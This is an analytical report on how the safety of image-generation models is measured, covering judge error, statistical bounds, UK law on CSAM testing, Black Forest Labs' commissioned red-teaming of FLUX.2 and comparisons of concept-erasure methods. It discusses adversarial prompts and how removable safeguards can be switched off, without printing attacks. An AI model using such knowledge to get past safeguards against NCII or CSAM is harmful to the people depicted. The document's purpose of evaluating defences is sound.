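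Papers on attacks more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to bypass a safeguard that succeed. One attempt may include many images or rewordings of a prompt, so this rate can be much higher than a per-image rate for the same model.

### The prompts

Ordinary prompts are harmless requests of the kind most users make. Indirect prompts don't name prohibited content but tend to produce it. Adversarial prompts are designed to get past the safeguard and produce prohibited content, either by a person or by a program that searches for wording that works.

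The best-known public set of indirect prompts is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). It contains about 4,700 prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion, in seven categories including sexual content, violence and self-harm. Few of them explicitly ask for prohibited content, so a model that has only learned to ignore the word "nude" will do badly on them. I2P has no category for NCII or CSAM, so a good score is weak evidence about either.

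A model's overall rate of unsafe images can depend heavily on the mix of safe and adversarial prompts in the test. Friedrich and colleagues tested each of their models on 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. For every model, about 1 percent of the images from safe prompts were unsafe. One model's rate over the whole set was 16.6 percent, which implies about 18 percent on the adversarial prompts alone. With equal numbers of safe and adversarial prompts, the same model's overall rate would have been just under 10 percent.

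The type of prompt used in testing also affects comparisons between models. In a safety report on seven leading AI models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave scores out of 100 to two image models that companies offer as hosted services. On standard benchmark prompts, Nano Banana Pro scored 60 and Seedream 4.5 scored 48. On adversarial prompts, they scored 54 and 20, so the gap widened from 12 points to 34.

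A fixed list of adversarial prompts also becomes outdated as the model changes, which is why AdvUnlearn keeps searching for new attacks during training. A developer can replay attacks found on the old version to see whether they still work on the new one. To measure how hard it is to find new attacks, the developer has to run a new search against the new version.

In image-to-image editing, each test request combines an uploaded picture with an instruction. Either can be harmless on its own, so the tester has to vary both. The judge needs to see the uploaded picture, because an edit counts as NCII only if the person in the upload is still identifiable. A model may also copy nudity that was already in the upload, which is a different failure from undressing someone. These differences make a single rate that pools text-to-image and image-to-image requests hard to interpret, since a model can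 be strong on one and weak on the other.

### The number of images per prompt

The same prompt can give a violative image from one starting noise and a harmless image from another. Suppose each image a model generates has a 5 percent chance of being violative, whatever the prompt. If a tester generates ten images from each prompt and counts the attack as successful when any of the ten is violative, the expected success rate is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. Both figures correctly describe the same model, but a reader who compares one developer's 5 percent with another's 40 percent could wrongly conclude that the first developer's model is safer.

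Generating more images from the same prompt helps show how reliably that prompt works, but it is less useful for judging how the model handles requests in general. A thousand images from 20 prompts can miss a weakness that one image from each of a thousand prompts would reveal.

### The judge

Most academic studies use automated judges to spare people from reviewing tens of thousands of potentially disturbing images. NudeNet is an open-source detector that locates body parts in an image and gives each detection a confidence score. The tester decides which parts count as nudity and how high the score must be, and both decisions affect the nudity count. LlavaGuard is a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) trained to check images against a written safety policy. The version that Friedrich and colleagues used covers nine categories, from nudity and sexual content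 to weapons, animal cruelty and disasters. Its overall "unsafe" rate can therefore fall sharply even if the amount of sexual imagery stays the same.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether safety training survives ordinary fine-tuning, combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard to judge whether images are safe. Many earlier studies had paired NudeNet with a classifier called Q16, but Alam and colleagues dropped Q16 because of evidence that it was unreliable. To check their own judge against people, they had three annotators each label 250 images as safe or unsafe and took the majority vote as correct.

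| Category | F1 | Safe images wrongly flagged | Unsafe images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.86 | 12% | 10% |
| Violence | 0.82 | 14% | 17% |
| Weapons | 0.88 | 10% | 8% |
| Brutality | 0.90 | 8% | 10% |
| Blood | 0.89 | 7% | 12% |
| Average | 0.87 | 10% | 11% |

F1 combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the judge flags. A perfect judge scores 1.

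An F1 of 0.87 is good enough to tell a bad model from a much better one. It is less reassuring when violative images are rare, because wrongly flagged images then outnumber real ones. If the true rate is $r$, the rate that such a judge reports is

$$r_{\text{reported}}=0.89\,r+0.10\,(1-r)$$

A model with a true rate of 20 percent would have a reported rate of 25.8 percent. If safety training cut the true rate to 0.4 percent, the reported rate would still be 10.3 percent, so a real reduction of 98 percent would appear to be 60 percent.

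In practice the distortion is probably smaller. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests, only about 1 percent of images from safe prompts counted as unsafe, so their judge can't have wrongly flagged one ordinary picture in ten. Validation sets tend to contain more borderline pictures, which judges often get wrong. A judge's error rates on one set of images can't be assumed to hold for another, so a developer who reports very low rates of unsafe images should check the judge on pictures from the mitigated model. Safety training may also lead the model to produce new kinds of picture, such as half-hidden or blurred nudity, that the judge classifies less accurately.

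Another precaution is to use several classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues scored their images again with three more classifiers and required all four to rank the models in the same order. Such agreement supports the claim that one model is safer than another, but it doesn't establish the size of the difference, because the classifiers may miss the same kinds of unsafe images.

People can apply rules that NudeNet can't, such as whether a nude figure is still recognisable as the person in the uploaded photograph. Black Forest Labs gave its human labellers rules of this kind for FLUX.2. But people also disagree, more often on some images than others. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), two annotators judged whether each of 2,000 web images showed a child, and they disagreed on only 15. Raters disagreed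 more on generated images, which can be ambiguous or malformed, and the researchers called that judgement subjective. The raters gave their confidence on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted an image as a success for the attacker if the rater was at least slightly confident that it showed the target. A stricter cut-off would have produced lower success rates from the same images.

Creţu and colleagues also argue that a defence against CSAM should aim to stop a model from producing images that offenders would find useful, which may depend on realism, apparent age or likeness to a particular child. By that standard, a crude, barely recognisable image matters less than a photorealistic one, but a count based on a content policy usually weights them equally.

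### The baseline, and three ways to state a result

The cleanest baseline for measuring a reduction is the same model just before the safety training, tested with the same prompts, starting noise, settings and judge. Any difference then comes from the training. Comparisons with other companies' models don't isolate the effect of the training, and their results depend heavily on which models are chosen. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. A new model will therefore tend to look safer beside its contemporaries than beside older models.

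The way testers choose prompts can exaggerate the measured reduction, even when the baseline is otherwise sound. For example, if each of 1,000 prompts has a 20 percent chance of producing a violative image before safety training, testers who generate one image per prompt will find about 200 successes. If they keep only those 200 prompts and run them again on the same model with fresh noise, about 40 will succeed. This looks like an 80 percent reduction, although the model has not changed. To avoid this error, testers can confirm each vulnerability with repeated images before listing it, or measure the baseline again on new images after choosing the prompts.

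Reductions in vulnerability are reported in three ways. The absolute rate is the share of images that are still prohibited after mitigation, for example 4 per 1,000. The percentage reduction compares that rate with the baseline. The ratio between models divides one model's rate by another's. Only the absolute rate shows how often the model will produce prohibited images under the test conditions. A 90 percent reduction from a rate of 50 percent leaves a rate of 5 percent, which is worse than that of a model that began at 4 percent and had no safety training. A ratio has the same weakness, since a model can be ten times safer than a very unsafe one and still be unsafe.

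### How many tries an attacker needs

Percentages give a poor sense of effort. Creţu and colleagues therefore count the images an attacker has to generate. If each image has a probability $r$ of success, the chance that $n$ independent images all fail is $(1-r)^n$, and the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-r)^n$. They define $Q$ as the smallest $n$ for which that chance reaches 95 percent. Solving for $n$ and rounding up gives

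$$Q=\left\lceil\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}\right\rceil\approx\frac{3}{r}\quad\text{for small } r$$

If a hypothetical model had a violative rate of 20 percent, the smallest and largest reductions that Black Forest Labs reports for FLUX.2, 77 and 98 percent, would lower that rate to 4.6 and 0.4 percent.

| | Before training | After a 77% reduction | After a 98% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violative rate | 20% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
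| Violative images per 1,000 | 200 | 46 | 4 |
| Old rate divided by new rate | 1 | 4.3 | 50 |
| $Q$ | 14 | 64 | 748 |

The stronger reduction makes the attacker generate almost twelve times as many images as the weaker one, although the two sound fairly similar. The last few percentage points of a reduction matter most, and the judge's errors also distort the measurement most in that range.

Whether 748 images is a serious obstacle depends on the attacker. At ten seconds per image, a home computer could generate them unattended in about two hours. Creţu and colleagues say a defence holds against a given attacker only if $t_1+t_2Q$ exceeds whatever time counts as unreasonable, where $t_1$ is the time spent modifying the model, $t_2$ is the time to generate and check one image, and $Q$ is the number of images the attacker must generate. The developer of a closed model can aim for a very large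 $Q$. The researchers argue that the developer of an open-weight model should aim to make $t_1$ about as long as training a new model from scratch, because otherwise an attacker can modify the weights and bring $Q$ back down.

$Q$ also assumes that the attacker draws a new prompt at random each time, which makes a model look safer than it is if prompts can be reused. A rate of 0.4 percent could mean that every prompt works four times in a thousand, or that 4 prompts in 1,000 work every time and the rest never do. $Q$ is 748 in both cases, but in the second, the first person to find a working prompt can reuse it or post it online, and anyone who has it needs to generate only one image. Finding that prompt may also take fewer than 748 tries, because attackers learn from near misses and reword their prompts.

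A low average success rate can include a few prompts that often produce prohibited images. Testers can find these by generating many images from each prompt and reporting the rates for the worst prompts alongside the average. If the worst prompt succeeds half the time, an attacker who knows it has about a 97 percent chance of at least one success in five images, however low the average is.

### What a clean test shows

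Finding no violative images in a test doesn't mean that the model's true rate is zero. A model with a true rate of 0.4 percent would produce no violative images in a test of 100 about two times in three.

When a test finds no violative images, the formula for $Q$ can be used to work out how high the true rate could still be. If the true rate were $r$, the chance of $n$ clean images in a row would be $(1-r)^n$. Once that chance falls below 5 percent, the tester can reject $r$ with 95 percent confidence. The highest rate the tester cannot reject is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 100 clean images the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and with 1,000 it could be 0.3 percent. If the invented model above, with its baseline of 20 percent, had produced no violative images in a test of 100 after its safety training, the result would support a claim of at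 least an 85 percent reduction. A claim of 98 percent would need about 750 clean images.

Very small counts give uncertain estimates. Four violative images in 1,000 give an estimated rate of 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.0 percent. If the rate before mitigation was 20 percent, the reduction could be anywhere from about 95 to 99.5 percent.

These limits hold only if the images are independent and the judge catches every violation. If the judge misses 11 percent of violative images, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $3.4/n$. The bound also doesn't cover prompts that the tester didn't try, however many images are clean. Creţu and colleagues point out that proving a model secure would require checking every possible prompt, every starting noise and every way of modifying the weights, which nobody can do.

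### The cost in quality and in harmless requests

A model can have a low violative rate because the mitigation damaged its general ability to generate images, so the rate is of little use without a measure of that damage. The two usual measures are FID and the CLIP score.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. The tester then calculates the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those numbers, which describes how they vary together, for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

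$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real pictures have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated pictures have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, FID is 1 because the generated pictures are right on average but too alike. Lower is better, and either poor image quality or too narrow a range of images can raise the score. Friedrich and colleagues calculated FID on 30,000 images generated from captions in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

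FID doesn't check whether a picture matches its prompt. A model that drew excellent dogs when users asked for cats, and excellent cats when they asked for dogs, would lose nothing. The CLIP score covers this. The tester passes the prompt $T$ and the image $I$ through CLIP's two encoders, $f_T$ and $f_I$, and measures how closely the resulting vectors point in the same direction:

$$\text{CLIP score}=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

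A higher score for how well the image matches the prompt is better when the prompts are harmless. A successful safeguard should lower the score on prohibited prompts, because the image should no longer show what was requested.

Both measures are averages over very varied pictures, so a model can lose the ability to draw a whole subject without much effect on either. When Creţu and colleagues removed images of children from the training data, CMMD, a measure similar to FID, hardly changed in most of their comparisons. Yet human raters found that one of the resulting models was worse at drawing playgrounds, and that the "mothers" in its pictures looked older. The same can happen with post-training, because a safeguard against nudity may affect swimwear, classical sculpture or medical illustration long before it affects landscapes.

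Over-blocking is the failure to draw something harmless because it resembles something prohibited. Testers can count a language model's refusals of innocent questions, but with an image model the judge has to check whether the requested object or person is in the picture. A sensible test uses harmless prompts that resemble prohibited ones and compares the results with the original model's, since that model will also fail on some of them. Park and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they checked that a model trained against bloody scenes could still draw ketchup. Over-blocking has no equivalent of FID that everyone reports, so it is easy to leave out. A developer can then lower the violative rate by making the model worse at harmless prompts, without the published figures showing it.

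### Why nobody can freely test for CSAM

Researchers can test a model for adult nudity by generating the prohibited images and counting them, but producing even one image of CSAM may be a crime, whatever the researcher intended. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that British law already forbids making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies could not verify that their safeguards worked, because they were legally blocked from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or NCII, or faced significant legal risk if they tried.

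The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides a way round this by letting the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences, including those on indecent images of children and intimate images of adults. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), a notice from a British Christian charity, the intended testers are technology companies and child protection charities. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it and withdraw it, and the regulations may make breaking the conditions a criminal offence.

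The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but no tester is protected until both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations in draft and the government then authorises that tester. A company that ran such tests on its own initiative could still be prosecuted.

Authorisation may matter even more for testing whether safeguards last. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, adapting or possessing a program for creating child sexual abuse images. The offence carries a maximum sentence of five years and takes effect on a date that ministers choose. A researcher who re-tuned a model to see whether it could produce such images might commit this offence before generating any. The testing defence can cover this offence, so an authorised tester could lawfully do the experiment.

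The US legal definition of CSAM covers any visual depiction of a person under 18 in sexually explicit conduct. It depends on what the picture shows, regardless of a safety researcher's motive. Creţu and colleagues, whose team included researchers at Georgetown University in Washington and in Europe, treated generating CSAM as illegal in their jurisdictions and ran no experiments on it.

Researchers use proxies instead. One is to measure separately how readily a model draws nude adults and how readily it draws clothed children. This shows whether the model has both abilities, but not how well it can combine them. To test a combination directly, Creţu and colleagues replaced sexual conduct with something harmless and measured how easily their models could draw a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and how old they look.

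The researchers acknowledge that their glasses proxy leaves out much of what abuse images involve. Their pictures contain faces, and any bodies in them are clothed, while abuse images may hide the face and depend on poses that aren't needed to show someone wearing glasses. The proxy could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to produce abuse images, and the researchers could not lawfully test this.

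## How much did post-training reduce vulnerabilities in FLUX.2?

Black Forest Labs reported on 24 February 2026 that post-training removed 77 to 98 percent of the vulnerabilities testers had found in earlier versions of its FLUX.2 models. It also reported that the finished models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. Both results come from tests it commissioned from an outside company, Cinder. They are good evidence that FLUX.2 became much harder to misuse with the kinds of prompt Cinder tried. They don't show how often a finished model produces prohibited images, and Cinder did not measure what happens once users train the models further.

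### How Cinder tested the models

Cinder tested five models. The largest is FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, which Black Forest Labs released on 25 November 2025. The other four are the [klein] series, released on 15 January 2026. They have 4 or 9 billion parameters, and each size comes in a base version for further training and a faster version that needs fewer denoising steps.

The work was a form of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Cinder examined early, intermediate and final checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Black Forest Labs used the findings to guide more safety training. The model card for the largest version, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, describes a last outside test of the checkpoint proposed for release, and the company approved the release based on that test.

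All the attacks were attempts to generate NCII or CSAM. Some used only text, and others combined text with one or more uploaded images. Some of the text prompts were open requests for prohibited content, while others disguised the request or built it from elements that are harmless separately. The attacks with images were instructions to alter or combine images of people into sexual or abusive content.

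Human labellers judged the outputs and noted how a model had avoided a request, for instance by ignoring the prompt or cropping the image. Black Forest Labs used these notes to help refine its training. The company does not explain what legal arrangements covered the search for CSAM, which took place before the British scheme for authorising testers existed.

The February results are based on about 3,800 prompts. The [dev] card lists about 2,800 for that model's final test, including the comparison with other companies' models. The difference may come from the later [klein] tests, but the company does not explain it.

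### The drop from earlier checkpoints

The 77 to 98 percent figure comes from comparing FLUX.2 with earlier versions of itself, so differences between companies can't explain it. This makes it the better evidence of what post-training achieved.

Black Forest Labs does not say what the range of 77 to 98 percent covers. It may cover the five models, with vulnerabilities falling by 77 percent in one and 98 percent in another. It may cover kinds of attack, in which case training could have removed nearly all the vulnerabilities to text prompts but left almost a quarter of those in photo editing. Or it may reflect different baselines, since an intermediate checkpoint that had already had some safety training would have fewer vulnerabilities left to remove. Someone deciding whether to build a photo-editing website on FLUX.2 would need to know which explanation is right.

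Even a comparison between checkpoints of the same model can include the effects of changes other than safety training. Cinder tested models before, during and after both safety training and distillation, which Black Forest Labs used to make the smaller and faster versions. If the earlier checkpoint of a [klein] model dates from before distillation, the reported reduction in vulnerabilities includes any effect of distillation.

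Distillation could affect safety because it is another round of training, on images the developer chooses. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes distilling FLUX.1 [dev], an older Black Forest Labs model, into a version that needs only a few steps. The researchers used only images with a low score for sexual content, which made up more than 90 percent of their dataset. Training on such a selection might weaken a model's ability to draw nudity even if nobody intended that. To isolate the effect of safety training, a developer would have to distil two copies of a model in the same way and give only one of them safety training. Black Forest Labs does not report such a test.

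The company used Cinder's findings to train the model further, which also makes the final score harder to interpret. Training against attacks that have just worked is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the model will then do especially well on a test that contains the same attacks or similar ones. Prompts written from scratch after the last round of training would better show how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. The company does not say how many of the final prompts were new. It also does not say whether Cinder chose any of them because they had worked on an earlier checkpoint, which would exaggerate the reduction.

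A second contractor, Alice, also found that the models were vulnerable before safety tuning. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) is Alice's case study of its work for Black Forest Labs. Alice's specialists wrote hundreds of prompts by hand and found that early checkpoints were susceptible to requests for sexually explicit images, NCII and inappropriate deepfakes. Black Forest Labs used the findings in retraining.

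The case study is promotional, though. It gives no rates and does not identify the version of FLUX, so it helps establish where the models started but not how far they improved. Alice's page dates it October 2026, but the security company ActiveFence already had the same text on its website in December 2025.

### The gap between FLUX.2 and other companies' models

Black Forest Labs had Cinder run the same evaluation on other companies' models to help assess marginal risk, meaning how much a new release adds to the harm people can already do with existing models. Someone who can already download a model that readily produces prohibited images gains little from one that does so a tenth as often. The comparison is therefore relevant to the decision to release FLUX.2, even if it is weak evidence about post-training. But this argument assumes that people use the models as downloaded. An attacker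 who wants FLUX.2's image quality might retrain it instead of using a model that is easier to misuse.

The rivals included models that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had recently developed or funded. These models differ from FLUX.2 in much more than safety training. Black Forest Labs filters nude and pornographic images out of its training data, so FLUX.2 may have had fewer vulnerabilities before post-training. Differences in architecture, text encoder and distillation could also contribute to the gap.

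The two published results allow a rough check on how much post-training contributed. Suppose that a finished FLUX.2 model has exactly a tenth of a rival's violative rate, $R$, and that post-training removed a share $d$ of its vulnerabilities. Its rate before post-training was then

$$\frac{R/10}{1-d}$$

If post-training reduced FLUX.2's rate by 77 percent, the earlier rate was about $0.43R$, less than half the rival's, and other differences explain part of the tenfold gap. If the reduction was 90 percent, the two models were equally vulnerable before FLUX.2's post-training, and post-training explains the whole gap. If it was 98 percent, FLUX.2 was originally five times as vulnerable as the rival, which is possible only if the rival's rate was 20 percent or lower. Black Forest Labs says the gap is more than tenfold, and a larger gap would lower all these earlier rates. The published figures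 are therefore compatible with post-training explaining either part of the gap or all of it.

The mix of attacks also complicates the comparison. Cinder tested a model on both text-to-image and image-to-image attacks if it or its model family supported both tasks, and otherwise on only one type. Suppose that FLUX.2 and a rival that can't edit images both produce prohibited images for 10 percent of text prompts, and that FLUX.2 also does so for 2 percent of editing requests. If half of FLUX.2's test consists of editing requests, its combined rate is 6 percent and the rival's is 10 percent, although the two are equally vulnerable to text prompts, the only attacks they both faced. If editing requests succeeded more often than text prompts, FLUX.2 would instead look worse than it is. Comparing all the models on text prompts alone would remove this problem.

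FLUX.2 also had an advantage because its developer had trained it using feedback from Cinder's attacks, and there is no indication that other companies had the same opportunity. The measured gap may therefore be larger than an attacker with different techniques would find. The gap also depends on the choice of rival models, because newer open models have tended to produce more unsafe images than older ones, as Friedrich and colleagues found.

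### Why the smallest models may have done best

Black Forest Labs found the fewest vulnerabilities in the [klein] models, which is encouraging because it expects most people to run these models on their own computers. The model card for one of them, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, has shown more than 229,000 downloads in a month. The company requires filters or manual review for the 9-billion-parameter versions but only encourages them for the 4-billion-parameter ones, so the safeguards built into the smaller models matter more.

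The result doesn't necessarily mean the small models had better safety training. They came out after [dev], so the company may have applied lessons from the earlier tests. They also process prompts differently. The 9-billion-parameter models use Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, as their text encoder, while [dev] uses a much larger model from Mistral.

A small model may also be worse at complicated requests of any kind. Some of Cinder's attacks asked for several people or pictures in one scene, which is difficult even when the scene is harmless. The reason an attack fails doesn't matter to someone running the model as downloaded. But if the model couldn't follow the instructions, its low violative rate is weak evidence that the safety training worked.

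Testers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the models harmless requests of similar difficulty. If [klein] handled those as well as [dev] but produced fewer prohibited images, safety training would be the more likely cause. Alongside the safety results, Black Forest Labs published Elo ratings, a general measure of performance that ranks models by how often people prefer their images in head-to-head comparisons. These ratings were for text-to-image generation, so they don't measure how well a model combines uploaded photographs.

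Another difficulty is that the company most encourages users to change the base versions, which include some of the models with the fewest vulnerabilities. The 4B Base card recommends that model for fine-tuning and LoRA training and describes it as undistilled for maximum flexibility.

### The rates that Black Forest Labs did not give

The company's chart shows violative rates relative to Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, which had the highest rate in the test. The accompanying text gives no absolute rates, so it is unclear how often the FLUX.2 models produced prohibited images. Suppose a FLUX.2 model had 5 percent of Hunyuan's rate. If Hunyuan produced prohibited images for 80 percent of prompts, the FLUX.2 model would do so for 4 percent, and an attacker would need 74 images for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one prohibited image. If Hunyuan's rate was only 10 percent, the FLUX.2 rate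 would be 0.5 percent and the attacker would need 598 images.

High absolute rates are plausible for adversarial prompts. In November 2026, Alice reported that half of all outputs from 14 image models tested on 1,510 such prompts were unsafe. Alice used its own prompts and rules, so its result can't be used to work out Hunyuan's rate in Cinder's test.

Black Forest Labs also gives no separate figures for NCII and CSAM, or for text prompts and uploaded pictures. A model with a combined violative rate of 4 percent could have a rate of 1 percent on three of four equally large groups of attacks and 13 percent on the other.

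The text also gives no margins of error, and they can't be calculated from the total of 3,800 prompts alone, because it is unclear whether every model received all the prompts or how many images Cinder generated from each. If Cinder divided the prompts equally among ten models, and then among text and image attacks for NCII and CSAM, each of the four groups would contain only 95 prompts per model. Two successful attacks out of 95 is a rate of about 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 7 percent, so Cinder could easily have missed a threefold difference between two models. If every model instead received all 3,800 prompts, each group would contain 950, and the interval for the same rate would be roughly 1.3 to 3.2 percent.

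The model cards for [dev] and [klein] 4B Base say the final models showed "high resilience" and did better than leading open-weight rivals, but they don't give the missing figures. For [klein] 9B-KV, a later variant that speeds up editing with several reference images, Black Forest Labs refers readers to the February results.

Outsiders also know little about the training. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) lists no paper, preprint, training code or data sources for FLUX.2 [dev] as of April 2026. NVIDIA's *flux 2 klein 4b*, a model card for one of the small models, lists the size of the training data as undisclosed. Developers of text-to-image models usually don't describe their training data in detail, according to *Haste Makes Waste?*. Without more information about the training, researchers can't tell whether FLUX.2's safety training resembled ESD, DUO or some other published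 method, so they can't use that method's known weaknesses to predict how FLUX.2 will behave.

### How far to trust a test that the developer commissioned

Black Forest Labs chose Cinder as the tester, gave it its instructions, decided which results to publish and wrote the published account itself. It also has a commercial interest in looking safer than its competitors. The figures may still be accurate, but the company's role makes the missing details more important, because without them a reader can't check whether it chose the most flattering way to present the results.

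Before publishing their comparison of models from different companies, Friedrich and colleagues sent each provider its results so that it could review them and improve its model. Black Forest Labs does not mention doing this for the companies in its own comparison. Such a review could have caught a wrong setting or an outdated version of a rival's model.

The arrangement with Cinder nevertheless produced evidence that independent researchers could not have obtained. Black Forest Labs released only the finished versions, but it gave Cinder earlier checkpoints to compare them with. Cinder also reported its findings while the company could still correct the weights.

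Outside testers also have less reason than the developer's own staff to rate a borderline image as safe, although a contractor may hope for more work from the developer. The developer could strengthen the evidence without publishing any dangerous prompts by releasing counts for each model and type of attack, the number of images per prompt, and how often two labellers agreed.

Independent researchers can't repeat the comparison with earlier checkpoints, but they can download the finished models and, within the limits of the law, compare different companies' models. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports such a comparison of seven publicly available models, which included Stability AI's SD3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version but not FLUX.2. The researchers switched off all external safety mechanisms to measure the models themselves, and collected 82,880 pairs of prompts and images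 using five sets of prompts.

No outside group appears to have repeated Cinder's test on FLUX.2. The claim of a tenfold advantage therefore rests on a single evaluation that Black Forest Labs, which benefits from the result, paid for or otherwise arranged. It is easier to accept that post-training made a large difference, though the exact percentage is much less certain. Black Forest Labs trained specifically against these attacks and had outsiders check several stages of the work, and published experiments on other models show that such training can suppress a great deal of unwanted content.

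### Fine-tuning was outside the test

Black Forest Labs says its evaluation "could not directly measure" how well the safeguards withstand adversarial modification, such as fine-tuning or LoRAs. It still expects the safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models, because an attacker should need more expertise, data and computing power. It also relies on sharing platforms to remove abusive add-ons. The company reports that standard moderation can nearly eliminate the vulnerabilities left in the finished models.

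The expectation is reasonable, but Cinder's results don't test it. Two models can have the same violative rate when downloaded but need very different amounts of further training before they produce prohibited images. One may never have learned to generate the content, while the other may have learned it and then been trained to avoid it. Prompting the finished models can't reliably distinguish these cases.

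The company doesn't explain why it could not measure this. The law on CSAM may be part of the reason, but it would not rule out every useful experiment. For example, Black Forest Labs could use prompts that don't involve real people or children to test a [klein] base model for adult nudity before and after fine-tuning it on ordinary product photographs. This would show whether harmless training weakens at least one part of the safeguard.

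The February figures, including the 98 percent reduction in one FLUX.2 checkpoint, also don't establish how safe newer models are, or how safe a model will be after a customer fine-tunes it. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, a 5.6-billion-parameter model that builds on work with video and audio as well as images. The company's newest model is FLUX 3.1 Image. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), the company offers businesses licences to FLUX weights, which they can fine-tune on their own data and run on their own infrastructure.

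## Does a lower rate mean the ability is gone?

A lower rate of unsafe images usually doesn't mean the model has lost the ability to make them. The best published mitigations prevent nearly all unsafe images on ordinary prompts, and a few also withstand hostile prompts. But when researchers looked for an erased concept in other ways, they mostly found that the model could still generate it. Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and none of it comes from FLUX.2.

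### Results on ordinary prompts

*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own safeguard with several others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts from four I2P categories. An automated classifier judged the images. The table gives the share judged unsafe and, in the last column, the CLIP score on harmless prompts, multiplied by 100.

| | Sexual | Violent | Political | Disturbing | Average | CLIP score |
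|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 73% | 28% | 33% | 19% | 38.2% | 26.6 |
| SafeGen | 2% | 10% | 32% | 8% | 13.4% | 24.6 |
| UCE | 14% | 7% | 17% | 5% | 11.1% | 25.2 |
| PromptSafe | 2% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 2.4% | 26.3 |

UCE cut the average by 71 percent and PromptSafe cut it by 94 percent, with less damage to harmless images. But PromptSafe works by adding learned vectors to each encoded prompt, with a small classifier setting how strongly they apply, and it leaves the image model's weights unchanged. A self-hosting user can leave out the vectors and classifier as easily as a filter, so the figures for UCE and SafeGen are more relevant to the developer of an open-weight model.

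The averages hide large differences between categories. SafeGen, which targets sexual imagery, nearly eliminated that category but did not reduce political content. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* reports that methods built for unsafe scenes also did not reliably stop offensive words drawn inside pictures, such as slurs on a sign. Two of the three methods tested garbled harmless lettering almost as badly as offensive lettering.

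Small differences in the table mean little. The published percentages are spaced about half a point apart, which suggests about 200 images per category. On sexual prompts, that would mean four unsafe images for PromptSafe and five for SafeGen.

A broader comparison gave much worse results. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 methods for erasing nudity, violence and horror together from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using about 8,000 images per method generated from four sets of prompts. Human annotators judged 42 percent of the unmodified model's images unsafe. According to an automated judge, AdvUnlearn removed 71 percent of the unsafe images, MACE 34 percent, UCE 26 percent and ESD-u only 5 percent. On one of the four prompt sets, ESD-u produced slightly more unsafe images than the original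 model. Chen and colleagues suggest that such methods depend on settings that suit one concept but not another.

The method with the largest reduction, 92 percent, steers the model during generation without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues say such methods may be unsuitable for open models because a user can disable them with a simple code change.

Neither a low nor a high unsafe rate guaranteed good pictures. ESD-u, which changed the model very little, had the best FID of the 13 methods at 17.8 (lower is better). AdvUnlearn scored 22.2, UCE 33.7 and MACE 51.2. MACE's images also matched harmless prompts worst.

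### One method, many scores

The same method can look excellent in one study and nearly useless in another. *VISUALERASE* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from which only nudity had been erased, and used a judge based on LlavaGuard. *Haste Makes Waste?* covers newer models and 1,000 more explicit prompts. This table shows how much UCE and ESD reduced the unsafe rate in each test.

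| Test | Model | Target | UCE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Four categories | 71% | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity, violence and horror | 26% | 5% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity | 100% | 93% |
| *Haste Makes Waste?*, judged by NudeNet | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Nudity | 24% | 66% |
| *Haste Makes Waste?*, judged by NudeNet | FLUX.1 [dev] | Nudity | 18% | 78% |
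| *Haste Makes Waste?*, judged by Stable Diffusion's safety checker | FLUX.1 [dev] | Nudity | 7% | 47% |

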